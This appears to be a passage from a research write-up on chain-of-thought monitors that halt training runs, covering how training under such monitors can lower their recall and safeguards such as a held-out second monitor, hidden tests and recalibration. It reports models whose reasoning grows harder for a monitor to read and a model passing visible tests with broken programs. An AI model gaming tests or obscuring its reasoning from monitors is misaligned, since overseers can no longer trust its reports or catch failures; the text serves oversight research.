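No published study appears to have trained a model under a monitor that halts its runs and then measured the monitor's recall again. Li and colleagues tracked false positives during training but did not measure what share of failing attempts the rule caught afterwards. Anwar and colleagues measured recall after training, but their monitor affected the reward and did not stop any runs.

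Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the halting monitor and one without, and then letting both copies finish every run on new problems. They would compare the monitor's recall on the two copies at the same false-positive rate. To reliably detect a fall in recall from 45% to 35%, they would need about 370 failing runs from each copy, or about 1,100 runs per copy if a third fail. They could also sort the failures into hesitant and confident ones to test whether a penalty like ESPO's changes the kind of error the model makes.

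### Safeguards and their costs

Developers can keep the monitor's signal out of training altogether, but they then have to let failing attempts run to the end. In ESPO's case, that would lose the 22% saving in tokens and about two points of accuracy. Stopping attempts without the −1 penalty only partly solves the problem, because a good attempt still loses its reward when the rule stops it. Leaving stopped attempts out of the training data removes that loss but brings back the data selection problem.

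Developers who keep the monitor's signal out of training also need to check for accidental exposure. OpenAI found its accidental grading of reasoning with an automated system that scans training runs for graders with access to the reasoning. Redwood Research warns against relying on this kind of check alone, because a new model can learn from an older model's transcripts, and training on outputs can also change the reasoning.

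A second monitor that plays no part in training can show whether a model has adapted to the first. If the first monitor's alarms become rarer while the second's don't, the model's reasoning has probably become harder for the first to read. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this safeguard when training models to disclose what had influenced their answers. The new reasoning was generally more informative to monitors other than the judge used in training. Developers who use this safeguard have to build a second monitor and apply it to at least a sample of runs. The second monitor also loses its independence if they repeatedly use it to choose between model versions.

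Fu, Li and colleagues also show how uncertain measured recall can be. Suppose a model gives a suggested answer 60% of the time when the prompt contains a hint and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The hint caused at least half of the suggested answers in the first group, but nobody can tell which. If a monitor detects the hint's influence in 70% of all the suggested answers in that group, its recall on those the hint caused could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. On one task, training raised a score based on the upper limit of recall by 12.5 points and lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.2.

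Outcome checks don't depend on the reasoning. They can compare an answer with the known solution, run hidden tests on a program, or inspect the files an agent has changed. The tests must stay hidden, since Anwar and colleagues' model learned to pass visible tests with programs that didn't work. To estimate recall, an operator has to check some runs the monitor let through and a sample of flagged runs that were allowed to finish. For a safety monitor, the flagged runs would have to finish in a simulated environment to avoid causing real harm. OpenAI advises developers who use its monitoring service to keep human approval for consequential actions, because the service can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

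Finally, after every model update, operators can retrain any probe the monitor uses and recalibrate the monitor, since the old limit on false alarms no longer applies. If the agent succeeds two thirds of the time, recalibration takes about 89 uninterrupted runs for a 5% limit and about 450 for a 1% limit.

Recalibrating a monitor's threshold restores its false-positive rate but not necessarily its recall. Yong and colleagues set a new threshold for each model at a 5% false-positive rate, and monitorability still fell to 0.68. Operators therefore need fresh failing runs to measure recall, as well as successful ones. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for its score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so other developers can repeat this part of the check without building their own tests.

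If recall has fallen, a developer can train the model to reason more openly, as Anwar and colleagues did, but this makes the reasoning longer. On GPQA Diamond, their method recovered 56% of the monitorability that training for brevity had removed, and added back about a fifth of the tokens that this training had cut.
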